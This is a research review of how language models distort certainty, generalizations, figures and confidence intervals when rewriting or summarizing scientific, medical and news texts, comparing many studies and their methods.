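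In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The first change looks harmless, and someone who compared the last version only with the one before it would not see how far the text had moved from the original report. Radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the science sentences, so repeated rewriting had more hedges to remove, although the experiment doesn't establish this as the cause. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had earlier found that wording and meaning degrade over long chains of rephrasing, but did not measure certainty.

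Larger models did not reliably distort less. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. It fell less between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (75.3%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (69.5%). Among the GPT models, it was 44.3% for the smallest, 39.5% for the middle one and 46.1% for the largest. In radiology, size made no consistent difference.

The totals don't show how much the models differed in the direction of their shifts. The largest GPT model, gpt-5.4, raised certainty in 15.1% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it in 49.9% and lowered it in 19.6%. A reader who used gpt-5.4 for science news would therefore see findings understated more often than overstated.

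The experiments on longer texts come closest to ordinary summarization. The models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts and summarized each in one sentence, and they paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched claims in the output to claims in the source, then compared their certainty. It found distortion in 15.0% to 24.8% of matched claims from abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% of matched sentences from reports. For abstracts, the models raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it, a much larger imbalance than for single sentences.

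These results deserve less weight. The researchers tested the radiology version of this judge on 160 pairs with a known direction, but they used the same pairs to refine it, and they had no such set for abstracts. The rates also cover only claims that appear in both texts, so they exclude any limitation that the model dropped. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark of clinical text, separately scores whether a model keeps a diagnostic statement and whether it keeps the statement's level of doubt.

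### Sounding certain and keeping the range

Certainty distortion measures how sure a text sounds, which is only loosely related to whether it keeps an interval. Suppose a model rewrites "Estimated job losses are 5.5% (95% interval 2 to 9)" as "Job losses are estimated at 5.5%." Many readers would find the two equally confident, so the rewrite would count as undistorted even though it drops both bounds. A rewrite could also keep both bounds but count as distorted because it changes "could" to "will".

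Something similar happened with a real finding. The source reported that doctors took 242 patients (4.7%) in one group and 95 (1.7%) in the other off a blood thinner because of bleeding. The rewrite replaced these figures with "significantly more patients" stopping treatment in the first group. The judge gave this pair −0.5, close to no difference, on a scale from −2 to 2 where negative scores mean that the source sounds more certain.

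The sentence-level design also can't show whether models preserve two-sided findings. Each source is one sentence, and the judge compares only its main finding, so the experiments don't test cases where benefits and harms are reported in separate sentences. They are good evidence that models often alter hedges, but they barely test the other features of an uncertain finding.

### Requests that push certainty up or down

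The user's instructions seem to matter a great deal. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a small test in which two models were asked to make invented, appropriately hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions strengthened or embellished the claims. Stricter rules reduced the share to between 60% and 63%. The word "compelling" invites exaggeration, so the test provides little evidence about neutral requests.

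Asking a model to make text withstand criticism can lead it to add hedges. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. It counted qualifications that had no support in the paragraph. In paragraphs analysing results, there were 0.04 per 100 words in both the human originals and GPT-4o's rewrites, 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6-astra's. Across all paragraphs, GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%.

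When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added such qualifications. When they asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning review, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many as they did when asked for a paragraph that would survive review. So recent models don't always strip hedges when they edit, and they can add hedges that the source lacks when asked to check its claims.

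Some of this caution was justified. Two annotators checked 58 claims against the full papers, most of which GPT-6-astra had apparently retracted. They agreed that it had changed 48 claims, and both judged 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The annotators checked 60 from three models, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Even a warranted retraction is unfaithful to the original. The sample is small and from one field.

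AI rewriting can change more of a text's meaning than its certainty. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, which came with expert feedback and the students' own revisions. They compared the texts using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The models' revisions moved the essays in a common direction and further than the students' revisions, which made small moves in varied directions. This happened even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections or minimal edits.

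An embedding also responds to style, so a large shift in it doesn't prove that a conclusion changed, but individual examples are clearer. One student argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed the hedge, so that America "is not ready", and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Another student listed several arguments on each side before concluding in favour. GPT-5 mini kept the list of benefits but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and would need development and regulation, so the passage no longer gave both sides in detail. Both examples come from opinion essays, not research findings.

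Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who used it heavily, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without access. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial usually provides, because participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more. Still, it shows that writing with a model can be associated with weaker positions as well as stronger ones.

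Observational data mostly fit the idea that models remove hedges, but other explanations are possible. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models arrived, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, though writing habits in the field may have changed for other reasons. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced passages in AI-drafted notes added hedges to 4,803 passages that had none and removed all hedges from 3,135. They may have found the drafts too confident, or may have been adding uncertain findings that the drafts lacked.

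### Whether judges notice a changed hedge

Many of these results depend on LLM judges, which can miss a changed hedge when the text around it changes too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judges decided whether the altered passage kept the original's meaning. In one version, only the planted words differed. In another, a model had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. The correct answer was always "no", so the table counts the wrong "yes" answers.

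| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. The rewriting model may have altered other claims too, but that should have made the judges more likely to reject a passage. In one case DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always", labeled it minor and approved the passage.

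The checklist covered qualifications, possibility, frequency and scope, among other things, and it removed most of the errors. Kaliutau did not test whether it also led judges to reject faithful full paraphrases. The judge used by Belem and colleagues has some protection against this problem because it is prompted specifically about confidence and mainly compares single sentences. A judge has much less protection when it is given a whole study, a fluent summary and a general question about whether the summary preserves the meaning.

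## Summaries of whole studies compared with their sources by hand

The most direct way to test a summary of a whole study is to read it next to its source. This is slow, so researchers either use simple coding rules or check few texts, and their findings depend heavily on what they looked for.

Two early papers found problems that keep coming up. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, had three people with medical training check GPT-3's summaries of 100 randomized trials. The summaries were mostly faithful, and omissions were more common than errors. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, tested GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT on reviews from Cochrane, an international organization that pools evidence on medical treatments. In the best setup,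 fewer than 10% of summaries contained a factual inconsistency. They called one type of error a *certainty illusion*, in which the summary expresses more or less certainty than the source. For example, one review had moderate-certainty evidence that adding a procedure on the brain's arteries to standard treatment raised the short-term risk of stroke and death. The summary presented this evidence as weak, which could falsely reassure a patient.

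### What Peters and Chin-Yee counted

In the largest hand-coded comparison, Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of 100 full-length clinical articles. There are many more summaries than texts because the researchers varied the model, prompt and settings, and repeated some tests.

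Two coders classed the conclusions of every text as restricted or generalized. A text counted as generalized if it had at least one of three features:

| Feature | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| *Generic*: a present-tense claim about a whole category, without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%" | After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients given aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients given enoxaparin | "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3 70B) |
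| Present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of early heartbeat | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for heart patients (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was much higher (kappas from 0.79 to 0.95) than for the faithfulness labels in TofuEval, probably because it is easier to agree on a verb's tense than on whether a sentence is faithful.

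An *overgeneralization* is a conclusion in the summary that is broader than the one in the source. Some summaries also narrow a conclusion, so the main measure is a net figure:

net overgeneralization = (summaries that broadened − summaries that narrowed) ÷ all summaries

The table gives the results for the newer models when the prompt was a plain request to summarize. The sources are 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalized conclusions.

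| Model | Broadened | Narrowed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 69% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 11% |

Only 80 of these abstracts had a restricted conclusion that a model could broaden, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of them. Its highest net rate, 73%, came from a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies.

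On the same abstracts, the older models had net rates of 31% (LLaMA 2), 30% (GPT-4 Turbo), 14% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and −1% (Claude 2). Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralize more. That is true of the LLaMA and Claude models here, but the GPT models' rates rose and then fell. The researchers used some models through a programming interface and others through a website with unknown settings, so age was not the only difference.

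They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated odds of a generalized conclusion were about 2.3 times those of the abstracts, with an interval from roughly 0.95 to 5.5, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a large one.

### Models against expert digests

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full-length articles with digests that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the digests (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in rates would be smaller. If 30% of the digests had contained such a conclusion, the models' rate would be about 68%, a little over twice as high.

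The pooled figure also combines models with very different results. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The researchers did not include Claude in this comparison.

The digests are a demanding standard because domain experts wrote them for other experts. The models might have done much better against university press releases, which often exaggerate, but nobody has used these rules to code AI summaries and press releases side by side.

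### Whether a change of tense matters

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that this method detects departures from the source's wording but cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Readers expect some interpretation in a summary, and researchers generalize far more freely in their discussion sections. On this view, changing "reduced" to "reduces" may be a normal part of summarizing.

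The objection matters more than it first appears because the headline rates may largely reflect changes in tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break the results down by feature for the four older models, but not for the newer ones. In each combination of these older models and prompts, the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion equals the number that changed past tense to present. Their definitions make this likely, since generic claims are always in the present tense and recommendations usually are.

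Still, a change of tense often comes with other losses. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. The summary leaves out the doses, the time limit and the lack of effect on body mass, and it adds a general claim of safety. A reader could easily reach a different conclusion from it than from the abstract. Both this and the coffee example count as the same error in the coding, although the coffee example is much closer to harmless. Its "does not" still turns one trial's failure to detect an effect into a general fact.

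The coding also doesn't measure whether a summary keeps hedges or intervals. Many of the claims counted as overgeneralized contained "suggests" or "may". A summary that stayed in the past tense but dropped a confidence interval would not have counted. The rates are good evidence that models broaden conclusions, but they don't estimate how often models drop the uncertainty from a finding.

Judging summaries against the abstract can also hide exaggeration. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), an open OpenAI model rated how strongly different parts of the same article stated the main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

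### Tests of later models

All ten models are now outdated, and there seems to be no full replication with current ones. Grawitch tried the three prompts on one article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same generalizations, but one article is too few to show that the problem has gone. *Generics in science communication* (2026) provides slight evidence that the problem persists, since ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science and human respondents clearly did not. But that is a stated preference, and the model might write differently when summarizing a paper.

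The closest test of newer models covers long reports with many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) took the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for qualifications and counterevidence. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 (it fits the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

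Across four sets of questions, the share of claims that scored 3 or more was 23% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The Claude models did worse than the GPT models, so the 2025 advice to prefer Claude may not hold for this kind of work. Some of the overstatement may come from models not reading their sources, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

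These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones. No one coded the claims by hand, and an agent told to look for counterevidence in every cited document will usually find some. A report with many sources also gives a model more chances to overstate.

Current models can often recognize an overstatement they have just made. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, so they were probably new. In 43 cases a model described a cited paper as nearly or fully answering the question, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. Other models did the grading, and the overstatements concerned how much of a question a paper had covered, not how far its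 findings apply. But the result suggests that models may overstate a source even when they can read it correctly.

### Cochrane summaries that kept their conclusions

The most reassuring evidence comes from Cochrane reviews. Each review has a scientific abstract and a *plain language summary* for readers without medical training. In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write three plain language versions of each of 275 abstracts about cancer treatments: one for a sixth-grade reading level, a more emotional rewrite of that version, and one that was simply easier to read.

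The researchers sorted the conclusions about whether treatments worked and were safe into three groups:

- *Conclusive*: moderate- or high-quality evidence shows that a treatment works, does not work or is equal to another.
- *Inconclusive*: the evidence points in one of these directions but is weak.
- *Unclear*: there is no evidence, or the authors give no clear opinion.

Each group has subcategories, including the direction of the effect. They found no change in category between the abstracts and any of the three versions. By this measure, ChatGPT did not turn weak evidence into a firm conclusion, even when asked for more emotion.

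That is a strong result, but perhaps a little too consistent. One researcher coded the summaries and another checked a 10% sample, with kappas from 0.80 to 1.00. If agreement was even slightly imperfect, a few of the 825 summaries should have changed category by chance. The coder may have known the original category and kept it in doubtful cases.

ChatGPT's summaries scored higher than the human-written plain language summaries for confident, authoritative language. On a 0–100 scale called *clout*, the human summaries had a median of 50 and ChatGPT's three versions had medians of 67, 80 and 71. Software calculates this score by matching words to a dictionary, so the score doesn't show whether a particular claim about a treatment became more certain. The comparison is also with the human summaries, which may be more or less cautious than the abstracts.

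Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, ran a blinded, randomized comparison. They took 18 recent reviews and compared the published plain language summary of each with one that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the abstract. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. The two editors also used a checklist based on Cochrane's guidance:

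| Checklist item | ChatGPT-4o | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes the results sufficiently | 94% | 61% |
| Gives satisfactory key messages | 89% | 69% |
| Describes the limitations of the evidence sufficiently | 64% | 36% |

The item on limitations is the most relevant to uncertainty. The gap of 28 percentage points has an interval of roughly 6 to 50 points, and the true uncertainty is greater because both editors rated the same 18 pairs. ChatGPT-4o still fell short in about a third of the assessments.

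The comparison was not entirely even, because ChatGPT-4o had a long prompt based on the same guidance as the checklist, and the human authors may not have followed that guidance. The two editors were also co-authors of the study. The checklist records whether a summary describes limitations well enough, not whether every statement matches the review. Still, the result shows that a model's summaries can be better than published human ones at telling lay readers about weak evidence.

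*SciZoom* provides similar evidence from machine learning. Two annotators checked 223 statements that models had written about the contributions of 50 papers. They rated 91.7% fully supported, 8.3% partly supported and none unsupported. A claim that had lost a qualification would probably be rated partly supported.

### How both results can hold

The two approaches would often give different results for the same summary. Suppose a review contains the sentence "In three small trials, patients who took the drug lived longer (low-certainty evidence)," and a model summarizes it as "The drug may help people live longer, but we need more research." The Cochrane coding would record no change, because both versions are inconclusive and lean towards benefit. Under Peters and Chin-Yee's rules, the summary would be an overgeneralization, because it turns a past result in some patients into a present-tense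 claim about the drug.

If the model writes, "In three small trials, patients who took the drug lived longer," it drops the warning about weak evidence, and the Cochrane coders might well notice. The other method would not flag the sentence, because it is still about particular patients in the past. Neither method would detect a missing interval around the gain in survival.

The Cochrane categories are also broad, so a model can change a summary's wording considerably without moving it into another category. Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, used a set of 4,405 human-written summaries, most of which were unclear (63%), with 27.3% inconclusive and 9.7% conclusive.

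Cochrane sources may also be easier to summarize faithfully, because Cochrane suggests set phrases for different levels of certainty. For example, it suggests saying that a treatment "causes a large reduction" in an outcome when the effect is large and the evidence is high-certainty, and that "it is unclear" whether the treatment has an effect when certainty is very low. A model can copy such a phrase or find a simple equivalent. In an ordinary trial abstract, the limits of a finding may be apparent only from the past tense and a description of the patients, which a summary can easily lose. The set phrases are also in the present tense, so under the other coding many Cochrane conclusions would already count as generalized, and a summary could hardly broaden them.

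Differences between models are unlikely to be the main explanation, because ChatGPT-4o had a net overgeneralization rate of 45% on medical abstracts but also outperformed human authors on the Cochrane checklist. The prompt probably matters more. Several early versions of the prompt used by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues led ChatGPT to invent content, leave it out or alter its meaning. They revised the prompt until this stopped in their pilot tests, which a typical user who asks for a summary won't do.

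*Trial Files*, a medical newsletter (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much the prompt can affect a summary. A reviewer compared AI summaries of 96 trials with their abstracts. With the prompt "Summarize this abstract", 44.8% of summaries correctly stated the number of participants, compared with 85.4% when the prompt listed the details to include. For the type of patient, the figures were 91.7% and 97.9%. The plain prompt therefore usually preserved who was in the trial but often lost its size, which readers need to judge how much weight to give the result. The reviewer did not check how certain the summaries sounded.

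### Expert ratings in oncology

In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable figures for models in oncology. Ten models summarized abstracts, mainly about prostate cancer, and a panel of five models checked individual facts against the sources. The average faithfulness score was 88.9% for the models' scientific summaries and 61.6% for human-written lay summaries.

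This comparison is heavily biased in the models' favor. The human summaries covered different papers for a different audience, and their writers often added background for lay readers. The panel checked these summaries only against the title and abstract, so a correct detail from elsewhere in the paper could count as invented. Tang and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2023 and left the human summaries out of their comparison charts.

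Human experts also checked some of the facts and agreed fairly well with the panel (kappa 0.67). But the researchers combined the experts' labels "Fact partly ok" and "Fact ok", so a claim that was correct except for a missing condition could count as fully faithful. Several of the researchers work for Pfizer, which sells cancer drugs.

In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments* (Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), two hematologists rated four models' descriptions of the evidence for six treatments for the blood cancer multiple myeloma and a related disease. The models had no source texts, so the study tested their recall as well as their summarizing. Claude 3.5 scored highest on every measure, with an average of 3.92 out of 5 for accuracy, and neither expert found any invented content in its answers.

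Even so, the experts' comments show that Claude often minimized or omitted evidence of the treatments' toxicity. In those cases, its descriptions lost one side of a two-sided finding, a problem that a perfect score for avoiding invented content did not reflect. A doctor who relied on these descriptions could learn how well a treatment works without learning enough about its harms.

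## What happens to figures, intervals and scenario conditions

A doctor who reads about a treatment also needs to know how large its benefits and harms are, and how precisely a trial measured them. A summary can misreport an estimate in three ways. It can give 6.5% when the correct figure is 5.5% ("If adoption is fast, estimated job losses are 6.5% (95% interval 2 to 9)"). Or, like some of the collapsed versions of the job study, it can give the right number without its interval ("If adoption is fast, estimated job losses are 5.5%") or without its condition ("Estimated job losses are 5.5% (95% interval 2 to 9)").

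Anyone who compares the digits with the source will catch the 6.5% but miss what the other two sentences leave out, and those omissions may well mislead readers more. Someone who reads 6.5% still learns that the interval runs from 2% to 9% and that the estimate assumes fast adoption, though a misprint of 65% would be much worse. Researchers have mostly counted wrong numbers, so there is far less evidence on missing intervals and conditions.

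### Wrong numbers in older systems

*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) studies one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered a new volcanic eruption and mentioned that an eruption in 2014 had killed more than a dozen people. A model wrote that the new eruption had killed at least 11.

The researchers built a checker called HERMAN to catch such errors. They trained it on real summaries and on copies in which they swapped a quantity for another of the same type from the article. A summarization model then wrote several candidate summaries, and HERMAN picked the one whose quantities had the most support. Three volunteers compared HERMAN's choice with the model's original one in 37 pairs. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in 7, a split that chance could easily produce.

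In one pair, the article reported that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. HERMAN chose a summary in which premiums would increase "by 9.5%", and all three volunteers preferred it to a version with "by 9%". The number 9.5 is in the article, but it is the new tax rate, an increase of only 3.5 percentage points.

The training data probably made matters worse. About 55% of the examples in the dataset had a quantity in the human-written summary, but fewer than 16% of the test summaries had a quantity that also appeared in the article. Training on such examples did little to teach models to take their figures from the source.

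Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, asked models to summarize management's discussion of results in 1,000 American companies' annual reports. One researcher checked the figures in summaries of 20 reports per model and found that 6.48% were wrong in Claude 2.0's summaries, 3.97% in Claude 2.1's and 5.74% in GPT-4's. The most common error was a *context mismatch*, in which a real figure from the report is attached to the wrong item, such as a $75 million profit reported as a debt. Invented numbers were rare.

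An error rate of 4% per figure is worse than it sounds, because Claude 2.1's summaries had 11.56 figures on average. If errors are independent, the chance that such a summary contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0397)^11.56 ≈ 37%

These rates are rough. The published percentages imply that the researcher checked only about 120 figures for GPT-4 and found seven wrong, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 11%. One figure published as an example of a context mismatch also looks correct. The summary says subscriptions made up 89% of 2018 revenue, and the report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017.

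Most figures in the reports never reached the summaries. The reports had more than 480 figures on average, over half of them only in tables. GPT-4's summaries had about six, and only 5% of those appeared only in the reports' tables. Research papers often put their intervals in tables, so a model that also took few figures from tables would miss many of them.

### Wrong numbers in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this audit with current models, and more recent error rates depend heavily on the task. Summaries of single medical papers are fairly accurate. In 30 newsletter summaries of trials from September and October 2025, Zorcic and colleagues found one wrong sample size (3.3%) and two wrong comparison treatments (6.7%). They did not count a missing sample size as an error. With so few summaries, the true rate of wrong sample sizes could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

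*Large Language Model versus Clinician Written Summaries of Research Papers* (Guthmann, Martin and colleagues) compared 24 summaries by Microsoft Copilot, running a GPT-4o-class model, with expert-written summaries for family doctors. Two raters found errors in 2 of Copilot's summaries and 9 of the experts'. These counts include all kinds of errors, not just wrong figures.

Models did worse when they had to handle many studies at once. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models drafted updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. Gemini stated 20 of 23 study end points correctly, and GPT 16 of 26. GPT also gave the wrong study data in 15 places and cited 12 studies that do not exist. Both models often described modest effects as "practice-changing", an error that checking only the figures would miss.

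*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports a test in which models filled in tables with data from 36 studies. ChatGPT-4o filled in 81.6% of the cells for background details, such as study design, without error, but only 64.4% of the cells for outcomes (95% interval 52.3% to 76.6%). These figures probably overstate the problem for summaries, because a model filling in a table has to attempt every cell, while one writing a summary can leave out a difficult figure.

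Extra training on a specialist subject can make errors much more common. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), 5.4% of a base model's outputs contained made-up amounts of money, compared with 82.5% and 90.8% for two versions trained further on financial text. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from an automatic pattern matcher that wrongly flagged faithful paraphrases in another category. Still, the gap is too large to assume that a specialist model is safer with numbers.

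A model can also replace a correct but unexpected figure with a more familiar one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers altered a drug dose in the source text, and the model sometimes "corrected" it. This risk is greatest for readers who want a summary of a surprising result.

### How often summaries keep an interval

Very few studies have directly measured whether summaries keep intervals. The closest is *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, in which Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) gave two 2023 versions of ChatGPT the full text of 62 randomized trials and asked for abstracts that followed the journal's rules and a standard reporting checklist. Assessors then checked 18 items without knowing who or what had written each abstract.

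| Item adequately reported | Original abstract | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Effect size and its precision | 94% | 42% | 16% |
| Harms | 66% | 15% | 13% |
| Who could take part | 76% | 55% | 18% |

*Precision* here usually means a confidence interval. GPT-3.5 always gave a conclusion, but it gave the size of the effect with an interval less than half the time. Its abstracts rarely contained invented items (0.03 per abstract, or about two in total), so a faithfulness score would have missed most of the problem. The assessors also found GPT-3.5's abstract the most readable in 62% of cases, and the original in 31%.

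GPT-4's results are harder to interpret. Four of its abstracts described an unrelated study, which suggests a problem with how it processed the papers. The checklist also combines effect size and precision in one item, so an abstract failed whether it left out only the interval or both the effect and the interval. The table therefore doesn't show how often only the interval was missing.

Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, report much better results. They had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts of 651 surgical trials from the full papers, with strict instructions not to invent anything. In the shorter of two versions, which had a 250-word target, the average score for reporting outcome results rose from 62.0% of the maximum to 80.5%, and the score for harms rose from 37.3% to 79.6%. These rewrites were on average 43 words shorter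 than the originals, so a model can include more of the findings in less space.

Some caution is needed because GPT-4o also did the scoring, and its agreement with experts on a test set of 20 abstracts was only moderate to good (0.71, interval 0.44 to 0.86). The original abstracts averaged only 9 points out of 25, so they were easier to improve on than those in the earlier study, which came from leading journals. The score for outcome results is also not a count of intervals.

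GPT-3.5's pattern may arise partly because models give more space to a result's implications than to the result itself. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers how much weight models give to information from what they include in summaries of different lengths. For trials, implications and recommendations scored 4.6 out of 5, and the comparison between treatment groups scored 3.2. Three people who rated the same items gave the implications and recommendations 2.0 and the comparison 5.0. When asked directly, the models also rated the comparison above the implications, contrary to what their summaries showed.

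Evidence on current models is less specific. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. Annotators rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness. Lost intervals are one of many things that could contribute to that gap.

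There seems to be no published figure for how often 2026 models keep confidence intervals when they summarize studies, or for how often any model keeps forecast ranges when it summarizes economics or climate science. The medical results are a poor substitute for the missing forecast figures because medical journals expect an interval in a trial abstract, while an economic forecast may show its range only in a chart or spread it over several paragraphs.

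The same gap exists for absolute risks. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for researchers, recommends giving both relative and absolute effects and illustrates this with a trial of two types of drug that reduce stomach acid. In one group 18.3% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 17.5% in the other. The relative risk was 1.05 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.10), and the absolute difference was 0.93 percentage points (−0.01 to 1.88). If a summary said that one type of drug "raises the risk of death by 5%", a reader might picture five extra deaths per hundred patients, when the estimate is about one and the data are also compatible with none.

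### Turning probabilities into words

Sometimes a summary replaces a range with a word. Suppose a report puts the chance of a flood at 10 to 30% and a summary calls the flood "unlikely". According to a table in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 33%. The summary is correct by that definition, but the same word would fit a chance of 1%, and the difference may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Readers also can't tell how precisely the experts know the probability, because "exactly 20%" would become "unlikely" too.

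Most readers don't know the official definitions of words like "common" and "rare", and supply their own. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reviews experiments on how people interpret the side effects listed with medicines. In one, 120 patients taking statins saw side effects described in words or numbers. They put the risk of a "common" side effect at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% when they saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the figures were 18.0% and 2.1%. So a summary that replaces a small number with "rare" may alarm readers instead of reassuring them.

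Some ranges are not probabilities. In the job study, 2% to 9% is a share of jobs, so a summary that turned it into "job losses are unlikely" would add an unsupported claim.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models choose such words. The researchers created 100 artificial predictions, each a list of 100 probabilities clustered around a central value. A prompt presented each list as a forecast of something such as floods, cancer or sightings of the northern lights. The model then picked one of seven words for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Calibration scores ran from 0 to 1. A model scored well if it used stronger words for higher values and used the full range of words.

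GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best models, two versions of Qwen3, scored 0.78 and 0.70. GPT-5.4's words differed from expert definitions by an average of 0.08 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. Most of the models had average errors of 0.24 to 0.41 and tended to make events sound more likely than they were. Seven of the nine models were small or older, so GPT-5.4's result is the better guide to what current systems can do.

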